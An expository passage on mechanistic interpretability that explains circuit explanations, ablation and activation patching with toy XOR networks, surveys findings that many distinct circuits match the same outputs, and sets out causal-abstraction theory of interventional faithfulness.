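# Interventional faithfulness as a test of circuit explanations of neural networks

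## What is a circuit explanation, and what does it mean to intervene on a network?

A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic steps, whose numerical settings come from training rather than from a programmer. Anyone with access to the network can read those settings, but a list of several billion multiplications doesn't explain why the network refused a request or got a sum wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the network's computation in terms a person can follow. One of the field's main products is the circuit explanation, a claim that a small part of the network, or a simpler model standing in for it, accounts for some behaviour of the whole.

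Interventional faithfulness is a standard for judging circuit explanations. An investigator changes something inside the network, makes the matching change in the explanation, and checks whether the explanation still predicts what the network does. Applying this standard requires knowing what the parts of a network are and what it means to change one.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A feedforward network is a graph of nodes joined by one-way connections, with no loops. The input nodes hold the data. Every other node multiplies each incoming value by the connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is the node's activation. In a network that answers yes-or-no questions, the last node produces a logit, a raw score that counts as "yes" if above zero and "no" otherwise.

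Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and three computing nodes:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

C = A − 2B − 0.6

C is the logit, and max(0, …) turns negative sums into zero. On the input (1, 0), A is 1, B is 0 and C is 0.4, so the answer is yes. On (1, 1), A is 2, B is 1 and C is −0.6, so the answer is no. The answer is yes exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0, so the network computes exclusive or (XOR).

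Language models are also graphs, but with larger nodes, many of which are attention heads. A model processes text as a sequence of word fragments called tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence. For each position, an attention head computes weights over the positions available to it, mixes information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to that position's vector.

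### Subcircuits, and what fills the gap

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of some of its nodes and connections, with at least one path from input to output. Choosing a subcircuit means choosing which nodes to keep and which connections to keep between them. The small network has six connections, so there are 64 ways to keep or cut them. Several subcircuits of one network may do the same job equally well.

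Running a subcircuit requires a third decision, which is what value to give the components left out. Suppose the proposal is that A and C suffice and B is dispensable. The formula for C still needs a value for B. Replacing a component's value with one that carries no information about the current input is called ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the main theoretical text on this subject, lists the usual replacements as zero, the component's mean over a set of inputs, its ordinary value plus random noise, and its value on some other input (resampling). In the small network, B equals 1 on one input out of four and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.25.

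| Input | Intact network | B set to 0 | B set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.6, no | −0.6, no | −1.1, no |
| (1, 0) | 0.4, yes | 0.4, yes | −0.1, no |
| (0, 1) | 0.4, yes | 0.4, yes | −0.1, no |
| (1, 1) | −0.6, no | 1.4, yes | 0.9, yes |

When B is replaced with zero, the subcircuit computes "at least one input is 1" and agrees with the full network on three of the four inputs. When B is replaced with its mean, the subcircuit computes "both inputs are 1" and agrees on only one. When B is resampled from a randomly drawn input, they agree about 69% of the time. The subcircuit keeps the same nodes and connections in all three cases, so its score means little without knowing what replaced the rest of the network.

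Cutting a connection is a finer intervention than removing a node. Suppose we keep all three nodes but cut the link from x₂ to B, and give B the mean of x₂, which is 0.5, instead. A still receives the true x₂. The network's output then equals x₂, a result that neither ablation in the table produced.

Full-sized models show the same sensitivity. In 2024, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examined a published circuit for picking the right name in a sentence. It measured the gap between the circuit's logits for the right and wrong names as a percentage of the same gap in the full model, so 100% is a perfect match. Ablating the nodes outside the circuit gave a reasonable average, although few individual prompts came close to 100%. Ablating the connections outside it raised the average to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit separated the two names more sharply than the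 full model did. The field has not settled on a convention since, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list incompatible metrics among its standing problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Target, proxy, and two different claims

The target network, or target, is the full network whose behaviour we want to explain. The proxy is the simpler object proposed as its explanation, such as a subcircuit or a short algorithm written in ordinary logic. Some researchers also train a more readable replacement for parts of the network and then look for circuits inside it. Such a circuit is a proxy for the replacement, which is itself a proxy for the target.

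A circuit explanation usually contains two claims: that a particular part of the network produces a behaviour, and that this part carries out a particular algorithm. The claims need different evidence. Méloux and colleagues call them the "where" and the "what", and sort the field's methods by which one the researcher tackles first. Some researchers find a subcircuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its nodes. Others write down a candidate algorithm and then search the network's activations for a place where it might be running.

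Ablation mainly tests where in a network a behaviour is computed. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a circuit as necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network takes its values from a different run. In the small network, B is necessary for XOR because each replacement in the table makes at least one answer wrong. A and C without B are not sufficient. The survey estimates that a circuit in a real network typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

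None of this settles what B is for. Geiger and colleagues make the point about ablation in general: it can indicate whether a network uses a concept, and it leaves open how. A claim about function needs an algorithm with parts of its own. For the small network a natural candidate has two true-or-false variables:

P = at least one input is 1

Q = both inputs are 1

Answer = yes if P is true and Q is false

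The proposal is that A represents P (true when A is above zero) and B represents Q in the same way. One could also read A as a count of the inputs that are 1, since it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The two readings attribute different computations to the same part of the network.

### Why a network counts as a causal model

Comparing an algorithm with a network part by part requires describing both in the same format. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) follows the now-standard approach of representing both as causal models. Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every mechanism. If the dependencies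 between variables contain no loops, there is exactly one solution.

The three equations for A, B and C already have this form. Supplying an input means fixing x₁ and x₂, and running the network means solving the equations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph.

The graph is causal in a literal sense. A causal model has to predict correctly what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the other mechanisms alone, and anyone can make such a change in a network by overwriting an activation, letting the later steps run, and reading the output. Someone studying a brain or an economy has to worry about unmeasured causes and about instruments that disturb more than they should, whereas an investigator can observe every variable in a network and set each one exactly. The difficulty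 is that the network's complete causal model, though available from the start, is far too large to understand, so researchers have to find a smaller one that is still true of the network.

### Four kinds of intervention on the same three nodes

The basic operation is the hard intervention. It deletes a variable's mechanism and puts a constant in its place, while every other mechanism stays as it was. The usual notation is do(B = 3). On the input (1, 0) the network normally has B = 0 and C = 0.4. Under do(B = 3), A is still 1, and C becomes 1 − 6 − 0.6 = −5.6. Nothing upstream of B moves. The value 3 is one that B never takes on any ordinary input, and the definition allows it all the same. (A broader class, soft interventions, swaps in a new rule rather than a constant. Cutting the link from x₂ to B earlier was a change of this sort, because B went on responding to x₁.)

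Zero and mean ablation are hard interventions with a particular choice of constant, do(B = 0) and do(B = 0.25).

Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the same network. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. The researcher first runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. They then run it on the same sentence about Germany. Finally, they repeat the Germany run with one component's activation replaced by the one stored from the France run. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that matters to the answer.

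In the small network, suppose the stored run has input (1, 0), where the answer is yes, and the second run has input (1, 1), where it is no. Patching B from the stored run into the second gives A = 2 and B = 0, so C = 1.4 and the answer changes to yes. Patching A instead gives A = 1 and B = 1, so C = −1.6 and the answer stays no. B therefore accounts for the difference between these two runs.

Mueller and colleagues express the size of such a change as an indirect effect:

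IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the output, x is the input, z is the node being patched, z₁ is its natural value and z₂ is the substitute. With the logit as the measure and (1, 1) as the input, patching B gives −0.6 − 1.4 = −2, which is negative because the logit rose. Patching A gives −0.6 − (−1.6) = 1.

An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input but sets one or more internal nodes to the values they would have on a source input. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, though usage varies and some researchers also count ablations as patching. In practice, researchers use patching to measure how much the output changes, whereas they use interchange interventions to test an algorithm, by making the same swap in the network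 and in the algorithm and checking whether the two outputs agree.

We swap node B, using (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the network, A keeps its base value of 1 and B takes its source value of 1, so C = −1.6 and the answer is no. In the algorithm, P keeps its base value, true, and Q takes its source value, also true, so the answer is also no. No ordinary input puts the network in this state, because A is 2 whenever B is 1. The algorithm still predicted the outcome correctly, which is evidence about its inner variables that the four ordinary inputs could not have provided.

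### Why anyone would want the prediction

People who explain a network often want to change it. Millière and Buckner hold that a good mechanistic explanation should give significant control over behaviour, for instance by allowing targeted edits to the computation. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or on a surface cue such as the mention of a demographic group. An engineer with a proxy for the model in which toxicity causes refusal can change the toxicity variable and see which requests the proxy then accepts. The engineer still needs to know whether the matching change to the real network would make it accept the same requests.

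The small network shows how the forecast can succeed or fail. Fixing Q to false in the algorithm changes its answer to "at least one input is 1". Setting B to 0 makes the network give that same answer on all four inputs. But setting B to its mean, another standard way to remove it, makes the network compute "both inputs are 1", which the algorithm doesn't compute under any setting of Q. The forecast holds only for edits to the network that the explanation pairs with the correct edits to the algorithm, so that interpreting and then intervening gives the same result as intervening and then interpreting. Checking this takes many runs and a decision about which edits to try. Checking that proxy and target give the same outputs without any edits takes much less work.

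## Why is it not enough that a subcircuit gives the same outputs?

The easiest check on a circuit explanation is to run the proxy and the target on the same inputs and compare their outputs. A proxy is observationally faithful over a domain, or stated set of inputs, if its output matches the target's on every input in the domain. Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the share of inputs on which a subcircuit and the full network give different outputs, so a subcircuit is observationally faithful when its circuit error is zero.

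Whether a subcircuit matches the full network's outputs depends on which inputs the domain contains and on what counts as a match. Even after we fix both, a network can contain thousands of subcircuits that match.

### Which inputs, and compared how?

The three-node XOR network from the previous section has no parts to spare. If zeros fill the gaps, cutting any of its six connections spoils at least one answer. Trained networks usually have more room, which we can imitate by adding a node D that is an exact copy of B:

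D = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

C = A − 2B − 2D − 0.6

| Input | Full network | D set to 0 | B and D set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.6, no | −0.6, no | −0.6, no |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.4, yes | 0.4, yes | 0.4, yes |
| (1, 1) | −2.6, no | −0.6, no | 1.4, yes |
| (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2, no | 0.2, yes | 0.6, yes |

The subcircuit without B and D is faithful over the domain of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not once the domain includes (1, 1). The subcircuit without D gives the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, but its logit on (1, 1) is −0.6, while the network's is −2.6. Comparing logits therefore reveals a difference that comparing answers on these inputs misses. If inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the answers themselves differ on some inputs, such as (0.6, 0.6).

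Testing on a wider range of inputs and comparing outputs more finely both help, but they can't distinguish every pair of subcircuits. The subcircuit with B set to zero has exactly the same logits as the one with D set to zero on every possible input, so a test based only on outputs can't determine whether to keep B or D.

A subcircuit that matches the full network on sampled inputs can also fail to match it on inputs very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image classifiers for subcircuits whose logits stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's on sampled images. They then checked the small neighbourhood around those images with a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a region. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, the tolerance held throughout the neighbourhood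 for 46.5% of the circuits. On TaxiNet, a dataset for guiding aircraft on the ground, it held for 9.5%. Using the verifier during the search raised both figures to 100% with slightly larger circuits, but finding a CIFAR-10 circuit then took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Verifiers also can't yet handle the largest models.

Comparisons between language models often ignore most of the output. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but researchers commonly look only at the most probable one. Two models then count as matching if both rank "Paris" first, even if one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The standard benchmark for circuit discovery uses only two of the roughly 50,000 probabilities. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and counts as correct if it gives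 "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a loose and a strict criterion on this name task. They used a method that learns which of GPT-2's connections to keep, and ran it from several random starts. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. When the method optimized only for the right name, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06. When it optimized for matching the model's whole probability distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34, which still means that most of the connections in that pair appeared in only one of the two circuits.

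### Counting every subcircuit of a trained network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each on XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every subcircuit, running each one with all other nodes and connections removed. They found 85 with perfect accuracy.

They then tried to read each of the 85 as a set of logic gates, layer by layer. For each node, they listed the activations it could take, given the readings already assigned to the nodes feeding it, and every cut-off that divides those activations into 0s and 1s. Each cut-off makes the node a particular gate. Node A in our small network takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes it "at least one input is 1" and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it "both inputs are 1".

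A reading of the whole circuit counts only if it is consistent, so that computing with the gates gives the same result as running the nodes and then translating their activations. In our three-node network this rules out the 1.5 cut-off. A and B would both read 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 0), yet the network answers those two inputs differently. The trained network left far more freedom. Its 85 circuits had 535.8 consistent readings each on average, or 45,543 in total. (The same study also found perfect alignments for two different XOR algorithms under interchange interventions.)

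The total of 45,543 readings leaves out those in which several nodes jointly stand for one gate. But many of the readings it includes are very similar. For one circuit in another trained network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings, and the first two differ only in the gate assigned to the output node. All 45,543 count as distinct explanations by the field's criteria, though a person would probably sort them into far fewer kinds.

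The problem is worse in wider networks. As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations (a circuit plus an interpretation of it) rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. These counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

Training a network on more tasks has the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went up to four gates, after which the change was no longer statistically significant. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers brought many more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks left one causal pathway with increasingly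 redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

They also looked for the problem in a larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its early layers have 128 nodes each, too many to list every circuit, but its last layers have only three nodes each. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those last layers. If the early layers contain one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because each late circuit can be combined with the early one.

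### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every subcircuit of a language model, but researchers can search for different ones that give the same outputs. Chen and colleagues ran a discovery method on the name task in GPT-2, then ran it again with a penalty on the connections it had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total. Both picked the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They shared 96 connections, about 4% of the distinct connections in the two circuits combined, which is close to the overlap expected by chance.

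Across 20 such runs, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that each ability has its own mechanism. But they also found that those 11 connections, run alone, still get over 90% of the names right. This points to a milder conclusion, that the circuits share a small part that can do most of the task.

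A model may be more likely to contain alternative subcircuits when it is less sure of its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. In 28 cases, overwriting the whole group changed the model's answer to a two-step question, for instance from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz checked whether two subsets with no neuron in common could each make the same change. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed.

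A method can find different circuits for the same task even when nobody is searching for alternatives. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied EAP-IG, a popular method that uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output, then keeps the highest-scoring connections. They applied it to three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. When they resampled a dataset with replacement, so that some examples repeated and others dropped out, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for fresh datasets of the same kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

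Changing the method's settings made a larger difference. In one Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores across examples and what it patches in produced a circuit whose overlap with the task's median circuit was 0.086. On another task, the overlap was 0.071 for a close variant of the method.

These figures are weaker evidence for rival explanations than they look, because the circuits from redrawn datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so many of them weren't observationally faithful. Méloux and colleagues also note that the instability fits with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it, because small samples and rough estimates could cause some of it. Either way, a reader who sees one published circuit can't tell how much of it reflects the model and how much reflects the dataset and the settings. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers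 report the overlap across at least 100 redrawn datasets, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address the part of the problem that comes from the dataset. They run a discovery method on many random subsamples and count how often each component is included. If the runs mostly agree, the component is kept or dropped accordingly, and if they are closely split, the method abstains. They can then prove, at a chosen level of confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples would not reverse any of those decisions. This makes the result stable but doesn't make it unique. A method that always kept B and dropped D in our four-node network would be stable, even though keeping D would match the outputs just as well.

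### Why not take the smallest?

Choosing the smallest circuit that works still leaves a tie between B and D in the four-node network. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity also failed to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different account of the computation.

"Smallest" is also ambiguous. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four meanings with a network that XORs the outputs of six nodes. Node 1 computes x₂, nodes 2 and 3 both compute x₁, nodes 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

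| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of its nodes breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | Node 1 |

Many discovery methods remove one component at a time for as long as the circuit keeps working. Such a search can get stuck at nodes 1, 2 and 3, where removing any single node does damage, although removing 2 and 3 together would do none. A more careful search might end at nodes 2 and 4, which don't include node 1, the true minimum. Trying every subset would find the true minimum, but this quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. Even the true minimum would not explain the whole network, because "the network copies x₂" describes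 only node 1 and leaves out what the other five nodes are doing.

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 shared connections in GPT-2 and found a path of just three that gets 86.7% of the names right by itself. But no single connection in this path was essential in the full model. Cutting any one of them breaks the path, yet accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, so the model must have another route to the answer. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which suggests that the other routes run partly through the same connections.

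### When several explanations are good enough

It may not matter whether an explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Physicists already accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

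Circuits that look different may also be samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, even repeated runs with the same kind of words gave circuits with an average overlap of only 0.39. But connections found only in the circuits for one kind of word, such as rare words, helped almost as much with other kinds. The connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. To check their procedure, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task with two rules that depended on different components, and the procedure distinguished the two.

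This answer is good enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs on inputs like those already tested. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to show that a hiring model ignores an applicant's sex, because a circuit that leaves sex out may match every output while another route in the same model uses it. It also does little for someone who wants to understand how the network works, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the lack of a unique explanation is a problem for that aim.

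Targeted editing is an even harder case, because an engineer who wants to remove one ability has to know which parts serve that ability and little else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and larger blocks across six tasks and five models. The circuits that two discovery methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Removing the EAP-IG circuit for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but the neurons in them changed from one example to the next.

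Matching outputs does not test whether a subcircuit controls the network's answer, as the four-node network shows. If A and B explain the network, setting B to zero should change the answer on (1, 1) to yes. If A and D explain it, the same edit should do nothing. In fact, the answer stays no because D is still there, but the logit moves from −2.6 to −0.6. The first explanation is therefore wrong about the answer, and the second is wrong about the logit. If we set D to zero instead, the explanation by A and D is wrong about the answer, and the explanation by A and B is wrong about the logit.

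## What does it mean for interpreting and intervening to commute?

The subcircuit made of A, B and C failed to predict the effect of setting B to zero in the four-node network. Calling this a failure assumes that setting B to zero in the subcircuit corresponds to setting B to zero in the network, and that the final answers are the right things to compare. The formal definition of interventional faithfulness expresses both assumptions as explicit maps between the network and its explanation.

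### Two routes to one result

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a simple example. A network takes three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and always returns their sum. A researcher proposes a proxy that first computes S = x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃. The researcher suspects that one hidden node, N, stores S.

The network returns 9 on the input [1, 3, 5] and 15 on [4, 5, 6]. To test the suspicion, the researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] but gives N the value it had on [4, 5, 6]. This is an interchange intervention, and there are two ways to find its result:

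- Intervene, then interpret: make the swap in the network, let the run finish, and translate the outcome into the proxy's terms.
- Interpret, then intervene: translate the swap into the proxy's terms, where it changes S from 4 to 9, and run the proxy. The result is 9 + 5 = 14.

If N stores S and the network uses it as the proxy does, both routes give 14. Other networks that add equally well give different results.

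| What N holds | What the network adds to it | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | x₃ | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| x₂ + x₃ | x₁ | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| x₁ + x₂, but no later step uses N | nothing, because other nodes compute the whole sum | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 |

These networks all give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The last row shows why it isn't enough to look inside a network without changing anything. A researcher could read S from N perfectly on every input, even though N has no effect on the answer.

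A single successful swap is weak evidence that the proxy is correct. If the second input is [4, 5, 8] instead, the proxy still predicts 14, and the network that stores x₂ + x₃ also returns 13 + 1 = 14. The two routes therefore have to agree for every swap the researcher allows.

### The square and its formula

The general version needs four ingredients. A network state is the full list of the network's values during a run: its inputs, every activation and its output. A proxy state gives a value to each of the proxy's variables. The state map, τ, translates network states into proxy states. The intervention map, ω, translates edits to the network into edits to the proxy. Together they form a square:

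```
edit to the network   -- ω -->   edit to the proxy
        |                                |
 run the network                   run the proxy
        |                                |
        v                                v
  network state       -- τ -->      proxy state
```

The square commutes if both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right corner end in the same proxy state. With L for the network, H for the proxy and Solve for the state that a model reaches when it runs, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as:

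τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)), for every allowed intervention i

Interpreting and intervening commute if editing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same state that the proxy reaches under the translated edit. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so in the adding example i includes both the choice of [1, 3, 5] and the new value of N. The equation compares whole proxy states, including the proxy's inner variables and its output.

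Neither map has to cover every case. In the three-node XOR network, τ translates the value of node B into the algorithm's variable Q ("both inputs are 1"), with 0 as false and 1 as true. Suppose τ also translated every other positive value as true. Setting B to 0.25 on the input (1, 1) makes the network output yes, but the algorithm outputs no when Q is set to true, so the square would not commute. The usual remedy is to leave 0.25 untranslated and remove that edit from the allowed set, but then the explanation makes no prediction about replacing B with its mean.

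Geiger and colleagues describe a common way to build the state map. The researcher first decides which nodes belong to which proxy variable, then runs both models on the same inputs and pairs up the values that occur together. This pairing can fail before anyone intervenes. In the network where N holds x₂ + x₃, N is 11 on both [4, 5, 6] and [0, 5, 6], but S is 9 on the first and 5 on the second. The map would have to translate 11 as both 9 and 5, so the proposed match between N and S fails.

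The direction of ω varies between authors. Geiger and colleagues use it to translate network edits into proxy edits, which suits a researcher who has edited the network and wants to know what the edit means. An engineer usually starts with a change to the proxy and has to find a network edit that translates into it. Several network edits may translate into the same proxy edit. If the square commutes, the engineer can use any of them, because all lead to the same proxy state.

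### What the two maps have to satisfy

The square comes from earlier work on causal models at different levels of detail. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) opens with a medical example. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL both translate into "raise total cholesterol", but they lead to different outcomes, so a model that contains only the total can't match both.

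Rubenstein and colleagues call one model an exact transformation of another if the square commutes for every allowed intervention and ω meets two conditions. Their models are probabilistic, so they compare probability distributions, while Geiger and colleagues compare single states.

First, ω has to be surjective, meaning that every allowed edit to the simple model corresponds under ω to at least one edit to the detailed model. Otherwise, an engineer could plan an edit to the simple model that has no counterpart in the detailed model.

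Second, ω has to preserve order. One intervention comes before another if the later one makes all the same changes and possibly more. Rubenstein and colleagues show what can happen without this condition. Suppose a detailed model has two variables that cancel out, so their sum stays at 0 unless someone intervenes. A simple model has one variable for the sum, Y, which normally varies. We could translate "do nothing" as "set Y to 0", and "set the second variable to 0", which frees the sum to vary, as "do nothing". All the probabilities match, but the simple model now represents an untouched system as an altered one.

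Requiring "do nothing" to translate as "do nothing" isn't enough. In another of their examples, the first variable is always 1. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting the first to 0 as well makes it 0. The second edit adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the simple model, where Y is the sum, the two edits become "set Y to 1" and "set Y to 0", which contradict each other.

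Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that even these conditions allow meaningless matches. If two unrelated models each have a single fixed input and no edits are allowed, each is an exact transformation of the other, because τ can translate every state of one into the only state that the other reaches. To prevent this, they require the match to hold for every probability distribution over inputs. They prove that this is equivalent to having a third map, from the inputs of one model to the inputs of the other, that makes the square commute on each input separately.

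*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes more cases that the original definition accepts, including one where the simple model lacks a causal link it should have. But the objection depends on how a theory uses probabilities. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the objection by requiring interventions and translations to commute whatever the probabilities are.

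If ω can be chosen freely, the square can also commute for models with different causal structures. Beckers and Halpern compare two models with the same two variables. In the first, X₂ copies X₁. In the second, the variables are independent. Suppose the only edits allowed in the first model set X₁, and the only edits allowed in the second set both variables to the same value. If τ leaves every state as it is and ω translates "set X₁ to 0" as "set both to 0", the square commutes in both directions. Each model then counts as a description of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first, because ω adds an edit to X₂ that makes up for the missing causal link in the second.

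Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. To translate an edit, they list every network state compatible with it and apply τ to each one. If the resulting set is exactly the set of proxy states compatible with some edit to the proxy, that edit is the translation. If no such edit exists, the original edit has no translation. In the XOR network, τ maps the states with B = 0 to all the proxy states where Q is false, so "set B to 0" becomes "set Q to false".

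Their voting example contains an edit with no translation. A detailed model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a simple model records only each group's total yes votes. Making voter 3 vote yes restricts that group's total to between 1 and 33. An edit to the simple model can only set a total to one number or leave it alone, so none matches this edit. Setting all 33 votes in a group does have a translation, because it fixes the total.

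They also require τ to be surjective, so that every proxy state translates some network state. Otherwise one could add an imaginary switch to the proxy, declare it always on, and write any rules for what happens when it is off. No test on the network would contradict those rules.

Beckers and Halpern call a match that satisfies these requirements a τ-abstraction. It is a strong abstraction if every possible edit to the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one. Sensible simplifications can fail to be strong abstractions. For example, a simple model of a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels might have two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half contains at least 2,500 black pixels. No edit to the pixels can set one count and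 leave the other free to take any value, so the simple model's single-variable edits have no counterpart.

### Giving each variable its own part of the network

Overlaps like the one in the pixel grid can't occur in a constructive abstraction, the strictest of these definitions. It divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each proxy variable, plus a group that the proxy ignores. Each proxy variable's group has its own translation, and these translations together make up τ. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others, and merging values that the proxy doesn't distinguish.

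Merging solves the problem with the four-node network, where B and D are copies of each other. If we assign Q to B alone, the square fails because D still passes on the original value after we set B to 0. Assigning Q to D alone fails for the same reason. But we can assign Q to B and D together, reading it as false when both are 0 and true when both are 1. Setting both to 0 on (1, 1) then changes the answer to yes, as the algorithm predicts, and swapping in any other pair of values from an ordinary input also gives the predicted answer. The square therefore shows that Q belongs to the pair, while we couldn't tell from matching outputs whether B or D belonged in the explanation.

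For a larger example, Geiger and colleagues hand-wrote the weights of a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Four nodes in the first hidden layer represent the first check, and the other four represent the second. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 81² ways to combine a base input with one source input, and 81³ ways to combine it with two. Geiger and colleagues used code to confirm that the square commutes for this network.

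A network trained on the same task may not have such a tidy layout. A node may contribute to several concepts, and a concept may be spread over many nodes, so overwriting whole nodes changes too much. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to interventionals. A hard intervention replaces a node's rule with a constant, whereas an interventional takes the old rule and returns a new one that can depend on it.

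Suppose a node's value is a number whose tens digit stands for one concept and whose units digit stands for another. An interventional that fixes the tens digit at 0 turns 374 into 304 and 918 into 908, so it changes the first concept and keeps the second. Setting the node to a constant couldn't do this, because it would fix both digits.

Geiger and colleagues work with sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary edits to separate variables. Edits to different targets must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same target must replace the first. Setting digits meets both requirements, but flipping a node between 0 and 1 fails the second, because two flips restore the original value instead of giving the same result as the second flip alone.

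In neural networks, the counterpart of a digit is often a direction in activation space. A researcher can rotate the coordinates so that one axis lines up with a concept, replace the value on that axis with the value from another input, and rotate back. For the trained version of the shapes network, researchers found a suitable rotation by optimisation, and the algorithm then matched the rotated network. The rotation is another choice in the explanation, and if the translation can take any form, passing the test means very little.

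### Two weak versions of the test

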